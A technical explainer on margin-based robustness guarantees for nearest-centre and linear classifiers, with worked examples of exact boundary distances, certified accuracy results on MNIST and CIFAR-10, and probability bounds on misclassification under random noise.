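# Margin-based robustness bounds for classifiers: how distances between class centres limit misclassification under input perturbation

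## What a margin-based robustness guarantee says

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Small changes to the input can change its answer, and for ordinary neural networks these changes are often too small for a person to notice. A margin-based robustness guarantee is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer for a particular input. The proof depends on the distance from that input to the nearest point where the classifier would give a different answer.

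In a simple two-dimensional example, one class has its centre at (0, 0), the other has its centre at (4, 0), and every input gets the label of the closer centre. The boundary between the two regions is the vertical line halfway between the centres. An input at (1.5, 1) gets the label of the left-hand centre and is 0.5 from the line. A perturbation of length 0.4 cannot move it across the line in any direction. A perturbation of length 0.6 can, but only if it moves the input more than 0.5 to the right, so one that points straight up does not change the label.

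### The basic terms

An input x is a list of d numbers. For a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784, and each number is between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A perturbation δ is a list of d numbers added to the input to give x + δ. It can come from an attacker, a faulty sensor or noise.

A norm is a rule for measuring how large a perturbation is. Two norms appear most often in this field, and Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the standard definitions:

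$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length. Turning one pixel from black to white has ℓ2 size 1, and so does shifting all 784 pixels by 1/28 each, which is about nine steps on the usual 0–255 grey scale. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so the shift of the whole image has ℓ∞ size of about 0.036, while the change to one pixel has size 1, the largest possible. A radius therefore means little unless its norm is stated. Distances between points are ℓ2 distances unless another norm is named.

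Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, note that straight-line distance is not meaningful for image data, which is why classifiers that use class centres first pass the image through an encoder. The encoder φ is the part of a neural network that maps the input x to a list of n numbers, its features z = φ(x). The class centre μ_k is the point in feature space that represents class k, usually the mean of that class's training features or a prototype that the network learns. A nearest-centre classifier gives the input the label of the centre closest to z. The two-class picture has no encoder, so z and x are the same point. Its centre gap Δ, the distance from a centre to the closest centre of another class, is 4.

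The boundary distance b(z) is the distance from a point z to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. It is 0.5 for the input in the picture. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) describes the same quantity as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. A robustness guarantee for z that is larger than b(z) would be false.

Many networks compute a score for each class and pick the highest, without measuring any distance to a centre. For these networks, the score margin is the difference between the two highest scores. A large score margin does not by itself show that a classification is robust, because the margin is not a distance to the boundary. Multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times larger but leaves the boundary where it was. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with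 ResNet-56, a standard image classifier. On one small photograph, the network had a score margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07.

What connects margins to distances in the input is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For an encoder this means

$$\lVert\varphi(x) - \varphi(x')\rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

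Suppose L is 5 and the features lie 0.5 from the boundary. A change of less than 0.1 to the image moves the features by less than 0.5, so the predicted class stays the same. If L is unknown, we can't tell from the 0.5 how much the image can safely change, because an unconstrained encoder can turn a tiny change in input into an enormous change in features. The same reasoning applies to scores. On the photograph that ResNet-56 handled badly, Brau and colleagues also ran a 1-Lipschitz network, which is built never to increase the distance between two inputs. Its guaranteed radius was about 0.24.

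### Stability, noise and correctness

People use the word "robust" for several different claims. Write f(x) for the class that the classifier predicts and y for the true class.

| Claim | In symbols | In the two-class picture |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case stability | $f(x+\delta) = f(x)$ for every $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < R$ | True for R = 0.5 |
| Stability under random noise | $\Pr[f(x+\delta) \ne f(x)] \le p$ for $\delta$ from a stated distribution | For a push of length 0.6 in a random direction, p is about 0.19 |
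| Correctness | $f(x) = y$ | Unknown: the geometry does not contain the true label |

A worst-case perturbation is the most damaging one of a given size, the one an attacker would choose. A random perturbation comes from a distribution that does not depend on the classifier. In two dimensions the difference is modest, since a push of 0.6 moves the example input across the line in about 19 percent of directions. In high dimensions the difference becomes very large, because only the component of a push toward the boundary matters. A random push of length 1 in d dimensions typically has a component of only about 1/√d in any given direction, which is 1/28 for a 784-pixel image.

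Fawzi and colleagues proved that a perturbation in a random direction must be √d times the boundary distance to change the label, up to a constant factor, provided the boundary is flat or curves only gently. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, reports the same scaling for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights. Noise can also be mostly random and slightly adversarial. If an attacker can choose any perturbation within a random subspace whose dimension is 1 percent of d, changing the label takes a perturbation only about ten times the boundary distance, which may still be invisible in a large image.

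Experiments showed the gap between crafted and random perturbations before theory did. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that crafted changes of size about 0.06 led to a wrong answer on every image of a handwritten digit, while Gaussian noise of size 1 still left 51 percent of the answers right.

Neither kind of stability guarantees the other. Even when p is small, there may be a rare harmful perturbation that an attacker could find by searching. A worst-case guarantee covers noise and sensor faults, as Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, but only when they are smaller than the guaranteed radius. Gaussian noise is often larger. With a noise level σ of 0.1 on each of 784 pixels, the noise typically has an ℓ2 length of about 2.8, so a guarantee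 of radius 0.5 does not apply to it, even though nearly all such noise may be harmless.

A robustness guarantee does not show that a prediction is correct. If the input at (1.5, 1) belongs to the right-hand class, the classifier mislabels it and continues to do so for every push shorter than 0.5. Brau and colleagues note that guarantees in general establish that a prediction is stable, so a confidently wrong model remains wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Proving correctness would require knowing the true label at the moment of use, which would make the classifier unnecessary. In the extreme case, a classifier gives every input the same label, so it is useless even though no perturbation can change its answer.

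Published definitions differ on whether the radius accounts for correctness as well as stability, so a reported radius is easy to misread. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) define a "guarded area" as a ball in which the classifier gives the true label, which requires both. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) sets the radius of a misclassified input to zero. Under Brau and colleagues' definition, a misclassified input can have a large radius.

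### Certified radius and accuracy under attack

A certified radius is a perturbation size below which the classifier's prediction for a particular input is proven not to change. To describe a whole classifier, researchers report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certified radius of at least a stated size ε.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and 60 of those 90 have a certified radius of at least 0.25. Its certified robust accuracy at 0.25 is 60 percent. Even if 7 of the 10 misclassified images also have a certified radius of at least 0.25, they do not count, because their labels are stable but wrong. The measure also assumes that the true class stays the same within ε. This is reasonable for small changes but fails once ε is large enough for a perturbation to turn a 3 into something a person would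 read as a 7.

Researchers more often measure robustness by attacking the classifier and counting the inputs it still classifies correctly. A successful attack puts an upper limit on an input's distance to the decision boundary, but an attack may fail only because it was a poor one. A proof gives a lower limit on that distance. True robust accuracy at a given ε therefore lies between certified robust accuracy, which can be too low, and accuracy under attack, which can be too high.

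Reported accuracy under attack has often been much too high. Khan and colleagues describe how Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, against 49 published defences. Accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one defence. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 defences and more than 30 for eight.

Certified radii have the opposite weakness, because they can be much smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that for a small network with ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation that an attack needed was 0.97. The typical boundary distance could have been almost anywhere between the two. After training designed to enlarge the guarantee, the median certified radius rose to 1.02, and the attack needed perturbations only about 1.7 times that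 size. The gap stayed wide on a larger network that classified photographs of house numbers. That network kept 86.9 percent accuracy against attacks of size 0.2, but the guarantee covered more than half of the test images only up to a radius of 0.029. We can't tell from these two figures how much of the difference was real robustness and how much was weakness in the attack.

A formula for a radius certifies a result only if the values used in it are proved. Khan and colleagues prove that, for an encoder with Lipschitz constant L, dividing a feature-space radius by L gives an input radius. In training, however, they enforce the limit on L only at randomly sampled points near the training data, so some pairs of inputs may violate it. They therefore describe their results as empirical, including 52.9 percent accuracy on handwritten digits under one strong attack of ℓ∞ size 0.20. That description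 seems right because, although the theorem is sound, nobody has proved the value of L used in it.

### From attacks to guarantees

Research on evading classifiers began with spam filters and other linear models. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) extended it to support vector machines and neural networks, using the classifier's own gradient to find the most damaging change within a maximum distance. The attack altered a handwritten "3" so that it was classified as a "7". Adding as few as five to ten keywords almost always got malicious PDF files past a linear detector. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers, coined the term "adversarial examples", and calculated the first layer-by-layer limits on how much a network could amplify a change. Guarantees for individual inputs followed in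 2017, when Hein and Andriushchenko derived a lower limit on the perturbation needed to change a decision. Their limit is exact for linear classifiers, but for neural networks they derived it only for a single hidden layer. A year later, Tsuzuku and colleagues used a faster calculation of L to reach a 16-layer network. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gave methods for computing the smallest label-changing perturbation exactly for nearest-centre classifiers. A 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues reviews ten years of work on networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit.

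A guarantee of this kind starts with the distance to the decision boundary, since every later figure depends on it. The noise model then determines the form of the guarantee, which is a radius for an attacker and a probability for a noisy sensor. If an encoder sits between the input and the centres, the guarantee also needs a limit, L, on how much the encoder stretches distances. The resulting radius is often too small to be useful, and the remedy is to train the network for a larger one. The last step is to check the guarantee, because an underestimate of L makes every certified radius look larger than it is.

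## How to compute the distance from a point to the decision boundary

When a nearest-centre classifier has one centre per class, the boundary between any two classes is flat, and a short formula gives the exact distance to it. The formula applies in the space where the centres lie, so z is the encoder's output, or the input itself if there is no encoder. The running example has three classes in the plane, with centres at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 8), and a point z = (1, 1) in the first class.

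### Why the nearest-centre rule is linear

The squared distance from z to a centre expands into three terms:

$$\lVert z-\mu_k\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 - 2\,\mu_k\cdot z + \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 .$$

Here μ_k · z is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it has no effect on which centre is closest. Dropping it and dividing the rest by −2 turns the search for the smallest distance into a search for the highest score:

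$$s_k(z) = \mu_k\cdot z - \tfrac12\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 .$$

This is a linear classifier with weights μ_k and offsets −‖μ_k‖²/2. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning from Positive Unlabeled (PU) Data* (2024) proves the two-class case, and the same argument works for any number of classes. In the running example, the scores are 0, −12 and −24, so the classifier correctly picks the first class. Without the offsets, the scores would be 0, 6 and 8, and it would pick the class whose centre is farthest away.

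### The exact distance

Suppose the classifier gets z right, so that the closest centre is μ_y, the centre of the true class y. (For a misclassified point, the centre of the predicted class takes the place of μ_y.) Adding a perturbation δ changes the comparison with another class j as follows:

$$\lVert z+\delta-\mu_j\rVert^2 - \lVert z+\delta-\mu_y\rVert^2 = \lVert z-\mu_j\rVert^2 - \lVert z-\mu_y\rVert^2 - 2\,\delta\cdot(\mu_j-\mu_y).$$

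As long as the left-hand side is positive, μ_y is closer than μ_j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the last term removes at most 2‖δ‖‖μ_j − μ_y‖. The left-hand side therefore stays positive whenever ‖δ‖ is less than

$$b_j(z) = \frac{\lVert z-\mu_j\rVert^2 - \lVert z-\mu_y\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert\mu_j-\mu_y\rVert}.$$

A perturbation of this length in the direction from μ_y to μ_j reduces the left-hand side to zero, so b_j(z) is the exact distance from z to the boundary with class j.

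The boundary distance b(z) is the smallest of the b_j(z). A perturbation shorter than b(z) leaves μ_y closer than every other centre, so the label can't change. No larger radius is safe. If j is the class with the smallest b_j(z), moving z by that distance straight toward the boundary between classes y and j gives a point equally far from μ_y and μ_j. No other centre is closer to this point, because the move was no longer than any of the other distances. Moving any further in the same direction makes μ_j closer than μ_y, and the label changes.

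In the running example, the squared distances from z to the centres are 2, 26 and 50. The distance to the boundary with the second class is (26 − 2)/12 = 2.00, and with the third it is (50 − 2)/16 = 3.00. The boundary distance is the smaller of the two, 2.00.

A farther wrong centre can have a closer boundary, so it isn't safe to compute b_j only for the nearest one. For example, if the third centre moves to (0, 3) and the point to (2, 0), the nearest wrong centre is (0, 3), about 3.6 away, and the boundary with its class is 1.5 away. The centre at (6, 0) is 4 away, but the boundary with its class is only 1 away.

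Another form of the same formula shows why. Write t_j for how far z lies from its own centre in the direction of μ_j. Then

$$b_j(z) = \tfrac12\lVert\mu_j-\mu_y\rVert - t_j .$$

The boundary is halfway between the two centres. Only the component of a displacement along the line joining the centres changes a point's distance to the boundary, so a perpendicular displacement of any size leaves that distance unchanged.

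### Two cheaper lower bounds

The hypothesis margin is half the difference between the distance to the nearest wrong centre and the distance to the nearest right one:

$$m(z) = \tfrac12\Big(\min_{j\neq y}\lVert z-\mu_j\rVert - \lVert z-\mu_y\rVert\Big).$$

To compare it with the exact distance, factor the difference of squares in b_j(z):

$$b_j(z) = \frac{\lVert z-\mu_j\rVert - \lVert z-\mu_y\rVert}{2}\times\frac{\lVert z-\mu_j\rVert + \lVert z-\mu_y\rVert}{\lVert\mu_j-\mu_y\rVert}.$$

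The second factor is the length of the path from μ_y to μ_j through z, divided by the straight-line distance between μ_y and μ_j. By the triangle inequality, this ratio is at least 1. Every b_j(z) is therefore at least half the corresponding difference in distances, which is at least m(z). In the running example, the hypothesis margin is (5.10 − 1.41)/2 = 1.84.

The two values agree when z lies on the straight line between its own centre and the wrong one, a condition that Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, state for classifiers that compare an input with every training example. The hypothesis margin does badly when z lies behind its own centre. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein place z at 0 on a line, with the right centre at 1 and the wrong one at 2. The boundary is at 1.5, so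 the exact distance is 1.5, while the hypothesis margin is only 0.5. (The paper prints 1 for the second value, but its own formula gives 0.5.)

A still simpler bound uses only the centre gap Δ of μ_y and r, the distance from z to μ_y. By the triangle inequality, every wrong centre is at least Δ − r from z. Putting that into the hypothesis margin gives (Δ − r − r)/2, so the order is

$$b(z)\;\ge\; m(z)\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta}{2}-r .$$

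In the running example, Δ is 6 and r is 1.41, so the bound is 1.59. The bound subtracts all of r, as if the displacement pointed straight at the nearest wrong centre, whereas the exact formula subtracts only the component in that direction.

The difference matters more as the number of features grows. Suppose a point has 64 features, each differing by 0.5 from the value at its class centre, so that r is 4. Suppose also that the point's displacement from its centre is perpendicular to the direction from that centre to the nearest wrong centre. If the centre gap is 6 and all other classes are much farther away, the three quantities compare as follows.

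| Quantity | Point (1, 1) in the running example | Point with 64 features |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distance b(z) | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Hypothesis margin m(z) | 1.84 | 1.61 |
| Centre-gap bound Δ/2 − r | 1.59 | −1.00 (no guarantee) |

With one centre per class and ℓ2 distances, there is little reason to use either of the simpler bounds for an individual input. The classifier has already computed the input's distances to the centres, and the distances between centres can be stored in advance, so the exact distance to the boundary takes only a subtraction and a division for each wrong class. Khan and colleagues use the hypothesis margin for a model with one prototype per class, and in places they describe it as the distance to the decision boundary. This errs on the safe side by understating the model's robustness in feature space.

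The centre-gap bound covers a whole region at once. Every point within 1 of the centre (0, 0) is at least 2 from the boundary. A designer can use this to decide how far apart to put the centres before there are any test inputs. The bound is also a convenient starting point for bounds on random noise.

### Linear classifiers and other norms

The derivation works for any linear classifier, including the final layer of most neural networks. If class k has the score s_k(z) = w_k · z + c_k, with weights w_k and offset c_k, the distance to the boundary with class j is

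$$b_j(z) = \frac{s_y(z)-s_j(z)}{\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert_2}.$$

In the running example, this distance is 12/6 = 2 for the second class and 24/8 = 3 for the third, as before. Dividing by the size of the difference in weights converts the score margin into a distance that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled.

So far the perturbation has had an ℓ2 size. For other norms, the only change is to the norm in the denominator, which becomes the dual norm. The dual of a norm measures how much a perturbation of size 1 can change a dot product. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of all the coordinates, and the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞. For a nearest-centre classifier that still compares ℓ2 distances, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that reaches the boundary with class j is therefore

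$$b_j^{\infty}(z) = \frac{\lVert z-\mu_j\rVert_2^2 - \lVert z-\mu_y\rVert_2^2}{2\,\lVert\mu_j-\mu_y\rVert_1}.$$

Voráček and Hein prove the general version with Hölder's inequality, which replaces the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality used above. The most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation moves every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction of the wrong centre.

Two pairs of class centres for 784-pixel images illustrate the effect of the norm, assuming no encoder and an input at its own class centre. In the first pair, the centres differ by 0.1 on every pixel. Their ℓ2 distance is 2.8 and their ℓ1 distance is 78.4, so the boundary is 1.4 away in ℓ2 and 0.05 away in ℓ∞. In the second pair, the centres differ by 1 on eight pixels and agree on the rest. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is almost the same, 1.41, but the ℓ∞ distance is 0.5, ten times that of the first pair. An attacker who can make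 a small change to every pixel therefore gains much more when the centres differ on every pixel than when they differ on only a few. In the running example, the choice of norm makes no difference because each wrong centre differs from (0, 0) in only one coordinate.

### Several centres per class

A single centre often represents a class poorly. People write the digit 7 with and without a crossbar, for example, and the average of the two styles resembles neither. Many nearest-centre classifiers therefore keep several centres for each class.

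The exact formula fails when a class has more than one centre, because a point that moves away from one centre may still be closest to another centre of the same class. Suppose the first class in the running example gains a second centre at (3, 3). The old nearest boundary point, (3, 1), was equidistant from (0, 0) and (6, 0). It is only 2 from the new centre, so it now lies well inside the first class. To reach the second class, z must get closer to (6, 0) than to either centre of its own class.

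The hypothesis margin still gives a valid bound after this change. A perturbation δ can increase the distance to the nearest right centre, and reduce the distance to any wrong centre, by at most ‖δ‖ each. The difference between the two distances therefore shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖, so the label can't change while ‖δ‖ is below half the original difference. This holds for any number of centres. In the example, the hypothesis margin is still 1.84.

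Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, proved the result for any number of centres, even infinitely many, and for any distance that comes from a seminorm, which is like a norm but may ignore some directions entirely. They define the hypothesis margin as the largest radius within which all the centres can move, each in its own direction, without changing the label of z. The margin therefore also covers errors in the positions of the centres. Moving the input by δ has the same effect as moving all the centres together by −δ. The hypothesis margin allows for this joint movement as well as separate ones, so it can't exceed the boundary distance. In the running example, the label flips once (0, 0) has moved 1.84 directly away from z and (6, 0) has moved 1.84 directly toward it.

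Voráček and Hein later showed that the bound needs only the triangle inequality, so it applies even where inputs can't be added or scaled. They also showed how to compute the exact distance to the boundary. For each wrong centre μ_j, one finds the point x closest to z that is at least as close to μ_j as to every centre of the right class. The smallest of the resulting distances from z to x is the distance to the boundary. When the classifier uses ℓ2 distances, each condition on x is linear, by the same expansion as before, so minimising the squared distance from z to x is a quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently. Lu Wang and colleagues had already solved the ℓ2 case for nearest-neighbour classifiers in 2019. Voráček and Hein added the condition that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, which rules out some perturbations and so enlarges the guarantee.

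In the example with the extra centre at (3, 3), the closest such point is (3, 0), which is 3 from each of (0, 0), (3, 3) and (6, 0). Its distance from z is √5, or about 2.24. The formula for a single pair of centres gives smaller values, 2.00 for (0, 0) and (6, 0) and 2.12 for (3, 3) and (6, 0). Both are valid lower bounds because z has to cross both lines, and the larger one is closer to the true distance.

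As a compromise, Voráček and Hein take the nearest centre of the correct class, apply the single-pair formula to it and each centre of the other classes, and keep the smallest result. This bound is never worse than the hypothesis margin, and the computation for both grows at the same rate with the number of centres. With ℓ2 distances, it is a better choice than the hypothesis margin even when quadratic programs would take too long.

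The advantage disappears for some other distances. If the classifier compares ℓ1 distances, finding the smallest ℓ2 perturbation is NP-hard even with one right centre and one wrong one, so no known method is fast in every case. If it compares ℓ∞ distances, the exact problem is easy for a single pair but NP-hard with several centres per class. The hypothesis margin can still be used in all these cases, provided the perturbation and the classifier use the same distance. It can also be nearly as good as the alternatives. For an ℓ∞ classifier of handwritten digits, Voráček and Hein report a mean hypothesis margin of 0.3545, compared with 0.3616 for their best lower bound.

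### Certified accuracy on digits and photographs

Both groups tested their bounds on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, without an encoder. Saralajew and colleagues used generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ), a training method that moves centres toward examples of their own class and away from others. They also tested a tangent version, in which each centre is a flat surface instead of a point, so that it can represent variations in how people write a digit. Voráček and Hein trained their own classifier, with 400 centres per class, to enlarge the pairwise bounds directly. Their comparison also included GloRob, a neural network with a deterministic guarantee. The table shows results for ℓ2 perturbations of size 1.58.

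| Classifier | How the radius was obtained | Ordinary accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ (2020) | Hypothesis margin | 95.8% | 34.4% |
| The same GLVQ model (2022) | Exact distance | 95.8% | 67.1% |
| Tangent version (2020) | Hypothesis margin | 97.1% | 44.7% |
| Voráček and Hein (2022) | Exact distance | 97.3% | 73.0% |
| GloRob network | Its own certificate | 97.0% | 62.8% |

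The certified accuracy of the GLVQ model rose from 34.4 to 67.1 percent without any change to the model. Saralajew and colleagues had also attacked the model and found that it still classified 67.6 percent of the test images correctly. Since the exact figure is 67.1 percent, their attack was close to the best possible, and nearly all of the gap between 34.4 and 67.6 percent arose because the hypothesis margin is a loose bound.

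Other results show the same looseness. On Voráček and Hein's own classifier, the hypothesis margin averaged 0.39 over the test images, while the exact distance averaged 1.99. For a classifier that uses every training image as a centre, Sitawarin and Wagner could certify only 9.8 percent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.5 with the half-difference bound. Voráček and Hein's exact calculation certified 52.1 percent for the same type of classifier. In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) certified 32.3 percent at radius 1 for a small GLVQ model that kept 59.6 percent accuracy under attack. Their new classifier kept 62.8 percent accuracy under attack, but they could certify only 15.2 percent. They attribute this to repeated use of the triangle inequality in the proof, which reduces the certified radius each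 time.

In 2020, the hypothesis margin was attractive mainly because it was fast to compute. Once the classifier has found the nearest centres, the margin takes one more arithmetic operation. Saralajew and colleagues certified all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, in about 15 seconds. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input, needed about as long for one image. A deployed system could therefore check every input as it arrives and reject those with a margin below a chosen ε. Any input that passes can't be the result of an attack smaller than ε that changed the label. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 on MNIST, this rule wrongly rejected about 20 percent of clean images.

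The exact calculation is slower but still practical. Voráček and Hein's classifier has 3,600 centres from the wrong classes for each image, so it could require solving 3,600 quadratic programs. The pairwise bounds ruled out most of these centres as too far away to matter. About a third of the correctly classified images needed no quadratic programs, and the rest needed fewer than two each on average. Certification took about half a second per image.

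Voráček and Hein's 2022 result of 73.0 percent was the best among the deterministic methods they compared. At a radius of 1.5, randomized smoothing reached 81.8 percent, against 75.5 percent for the nearest-centre classifier. At radius 2, that version of smoothing could certify nothing, while the nearest-centre classifier still reached 56.1 percent.

Photographs were much harder to classify, and on CIFAR-10 the classifier that compared raw pixels got only 49.2 percent right before any perturbation. Voráček and Hein therefore switched to LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the features of two images in a fixed, pretrained network and agrees better with human judgements of similarity. LPIPS is an ordinary ℓ2 distance between features, so the same formulas apply. Ordinary accuracy rose to 80.3 percent, and certified robust accuracy was 40.5 percent. An earlier network trained against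 LPIPS attacks had an ordinary accuracy of 71.6 percent and an accuracy under attack of 9.8 percent. The discussion of these results gives no radius, so they are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

The guarantee also holds only for perturbations that are small in LPIPS. When Voráček and Hein attacked the pixels instead, accuracy fell to 5 percent at an ℓ2 size of 0.5 and to zero at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, a change that is hard to see. Their guarantee did not include a Lipschitz constant for the pretrained network, so it did not apply to perturbations measured in pixel space.

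## How to bound the chance of error under random noise

Random noise is often much longer than the boundary distance and still rarely changes the label, so the useful guarantee is a bound on the probability of error. The simplest case adds noise δ directly to z, in the space where the centres lie. (Noise in the input first passes through the encoder, which can stretch it.) Suppose the classifier labels z correctly without noise, and the n coordinates of δ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An error then means that z + δ gets a different label.

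### The chance of crossing one boundary

The noise carries z across the boundary with class j when its component in the direction from μ_y to μ_j exceeds b_j(z). Write u_j for the vector of length 1 in that direction. The component is u_j · δ, a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is zero, and its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared coordinates of u_j, which is 1. The component therefore has standard deviation σ in every direction, however many coordinates z has, and

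$$\Pr\big[\,z+\delta \text{ is closer to } \mu_j \text{ than to } \mu_y\,\big] = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{b_j(z)}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. In the running example, the point (1, 1) is at distance 2 from one boundary and 3 from the other. With σ = 1, the chances that noise moves the point across them are Φ(−2) = 2.28 percent and Φ(−3) = 0.13 percent.

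### Bounds for several classes

An error occurs when the noisy point crosses at least one boundary. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no smaller than the chance of the likeliest one and no larger than the sum of all the chances, a pair of limits that Chugg (2015), in *Notes on Performance Bounds*, applies to radio receivers. For the classifier they give

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{b(z)}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; \Pr[\text{error}] \;\le\; \sum_{j\ne y}\Phi\!\left(-\frac{b_j(z)}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; (K-1)\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{b(z)}{\sigma}\right).$$

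The sum is known as the union bound. In the running example, the error lies between 2.28 and 2.41 percent.

Where the true error falls between these limits depends on the angles between the boundaries. The two boundaries in the example are perpendicular, so the crossings are independent and the exact error is 1 − (1 − 0.02275)(1 − 0.00135), or 2.407 percent. The union bound is slightly higher because it double-counts noise that crosses both boundaries. If the third centre moves from (0, 8) to (8, 0), its boundary is still 3 away but lies directly behind the boundary with the second class. Any noise that crosses it also crosses the nearer one, so the error equals the lower limit, 2.28 percent.

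*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the exact error for any linear classifier as a multivariate Gaussian probability that depends on the distances b_j and the angles between the u_j. The boundaries in the paper's networks were far from perpendicular, so the probability has no closed form and has to be estimated by sampling in K − 1 dimensions. The union bound needs no sampling and can't understate the error.

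For a point at its own centre, each boundary is half the distance between two centres away, so b is Δ/2 and the error is at most

$$(K-1)\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right).$$

Communications engineers use the same formula. A transmitter sends one of K signal points, the channel adds Gaussian noise, and the receiver picks the nearest point. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Performance of small signal sets* derives the union bound for this receiver and a common shortcut that keeps only the terms for the transmitted point's nearest neighbours. For a point at (0, 0) in the running example, the boundaries are 3 and 4 away. The shortcut gives 0.135 percent and the full sum 0.138 percent. The centre-gap formula gives 0.27 percent because it treats both boundaries as 3 away. The shortcut can fall below the true error, so it does not give a guarantee. *Asymptotic Comparison of ML and MAP Detectors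 for Multidimensional Constellations* (Alvarado, Agrell and Brännström, 2016) proves that the full union bound becomes tight as the signal grows stronger relative to the noise.

With many classes and strong noise, the union bound can exceed 1, which makes it useless. For 1,000 classes with every boundary 2σ away, it is about 23. But the chance of crossing a boundary falls quickly with distance, so at 5σ the bound is only 0.0003.

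Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, derive another bound for a linear rule that assigns each input to one of K simple models. They first limit the average size of the largest of the K − 1 noise terms, then the chance of going well above that average. When the weight vectors are all equally far apart, their result is

$$\Pr[\text{error}] \le \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{b}{\sigma}-\sqrt{2\ln(K-1)}\Big)^2\right) \quad\text{if } \tfrac{b}{\sigma} > \sqrt{2\ln(K-1)},$$

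and below that distance it gives no information. The formula shows how slowly the required distance grows with the number of classes. As a bound, though, it is never better than the union bound. For 1,000 classes at 5σ it gives 0.44, more than a thousand times the union bound's 0.0003.

If a class has several centres, the upper bound still holds when the sum runs over every wrong centre and each b_j uses the right centre nearest to z, because an error requires the noisy point to be closer to some wrong centre than to that right one. The lower bound fails, as does the exact distance formula.

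### Noise that is not Gaussian

Weaker assumptions about the noise lead to larger bounds. A random variable X with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2} \quad\text{for every } \lambda .$$

This condition rules out heavy tails. It holds for noise that adds +σ or −σ with equal probability, and for rounding errors spread evenly on both sides of zero, with σ equal to their standard deviation. If the coordinates of the noise are independent and all satisfy the condition, so does the component u_j · δ, with the same σ. Markov's inequality limits the chance that a positive quantity exceeds some level to its mean divided by that level. Applied to e^{λX}, it gives

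$$\Pr[X\ge b]\;\le\; e^{-\lambda b}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big]\;\le\; e^{-\lambda b+\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$$

for any positive λ. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = b/σ², where it equals e^{−b²/2σ²}.

Sometimes an engineer has only a measured variance for the noise. If the component toward the boundary has mean zero and variance at most σ², and the boundary is at distance b, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits the chance of reaching it to σ²/(σ² + b²). No better bound is possible from the variance alone. For example, with σ = 1 and b = 2, the bound is 20 percent. A component that equals 2 with probability 0.2 and −0.5 with probability 0.8 has mean 0 and variance 1, and it reaches the boundary exactly 20 percent of the time.

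| Assumption about the noise | Bound for one boundary | At b = 2σ | At b = 5σ | Distance needed for 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Φ(−b/σ), exact | 0.023 | 0.0000003 | 3.1σ |
| Sub-Gaussian | e^{−b²/2σ²} | 0.135 | 0.000004 | 3.7σ |
| Mean zero and variance σ² only | σ²/(σ² + b²) | 0.20 | 0.038 | 31.6σ |

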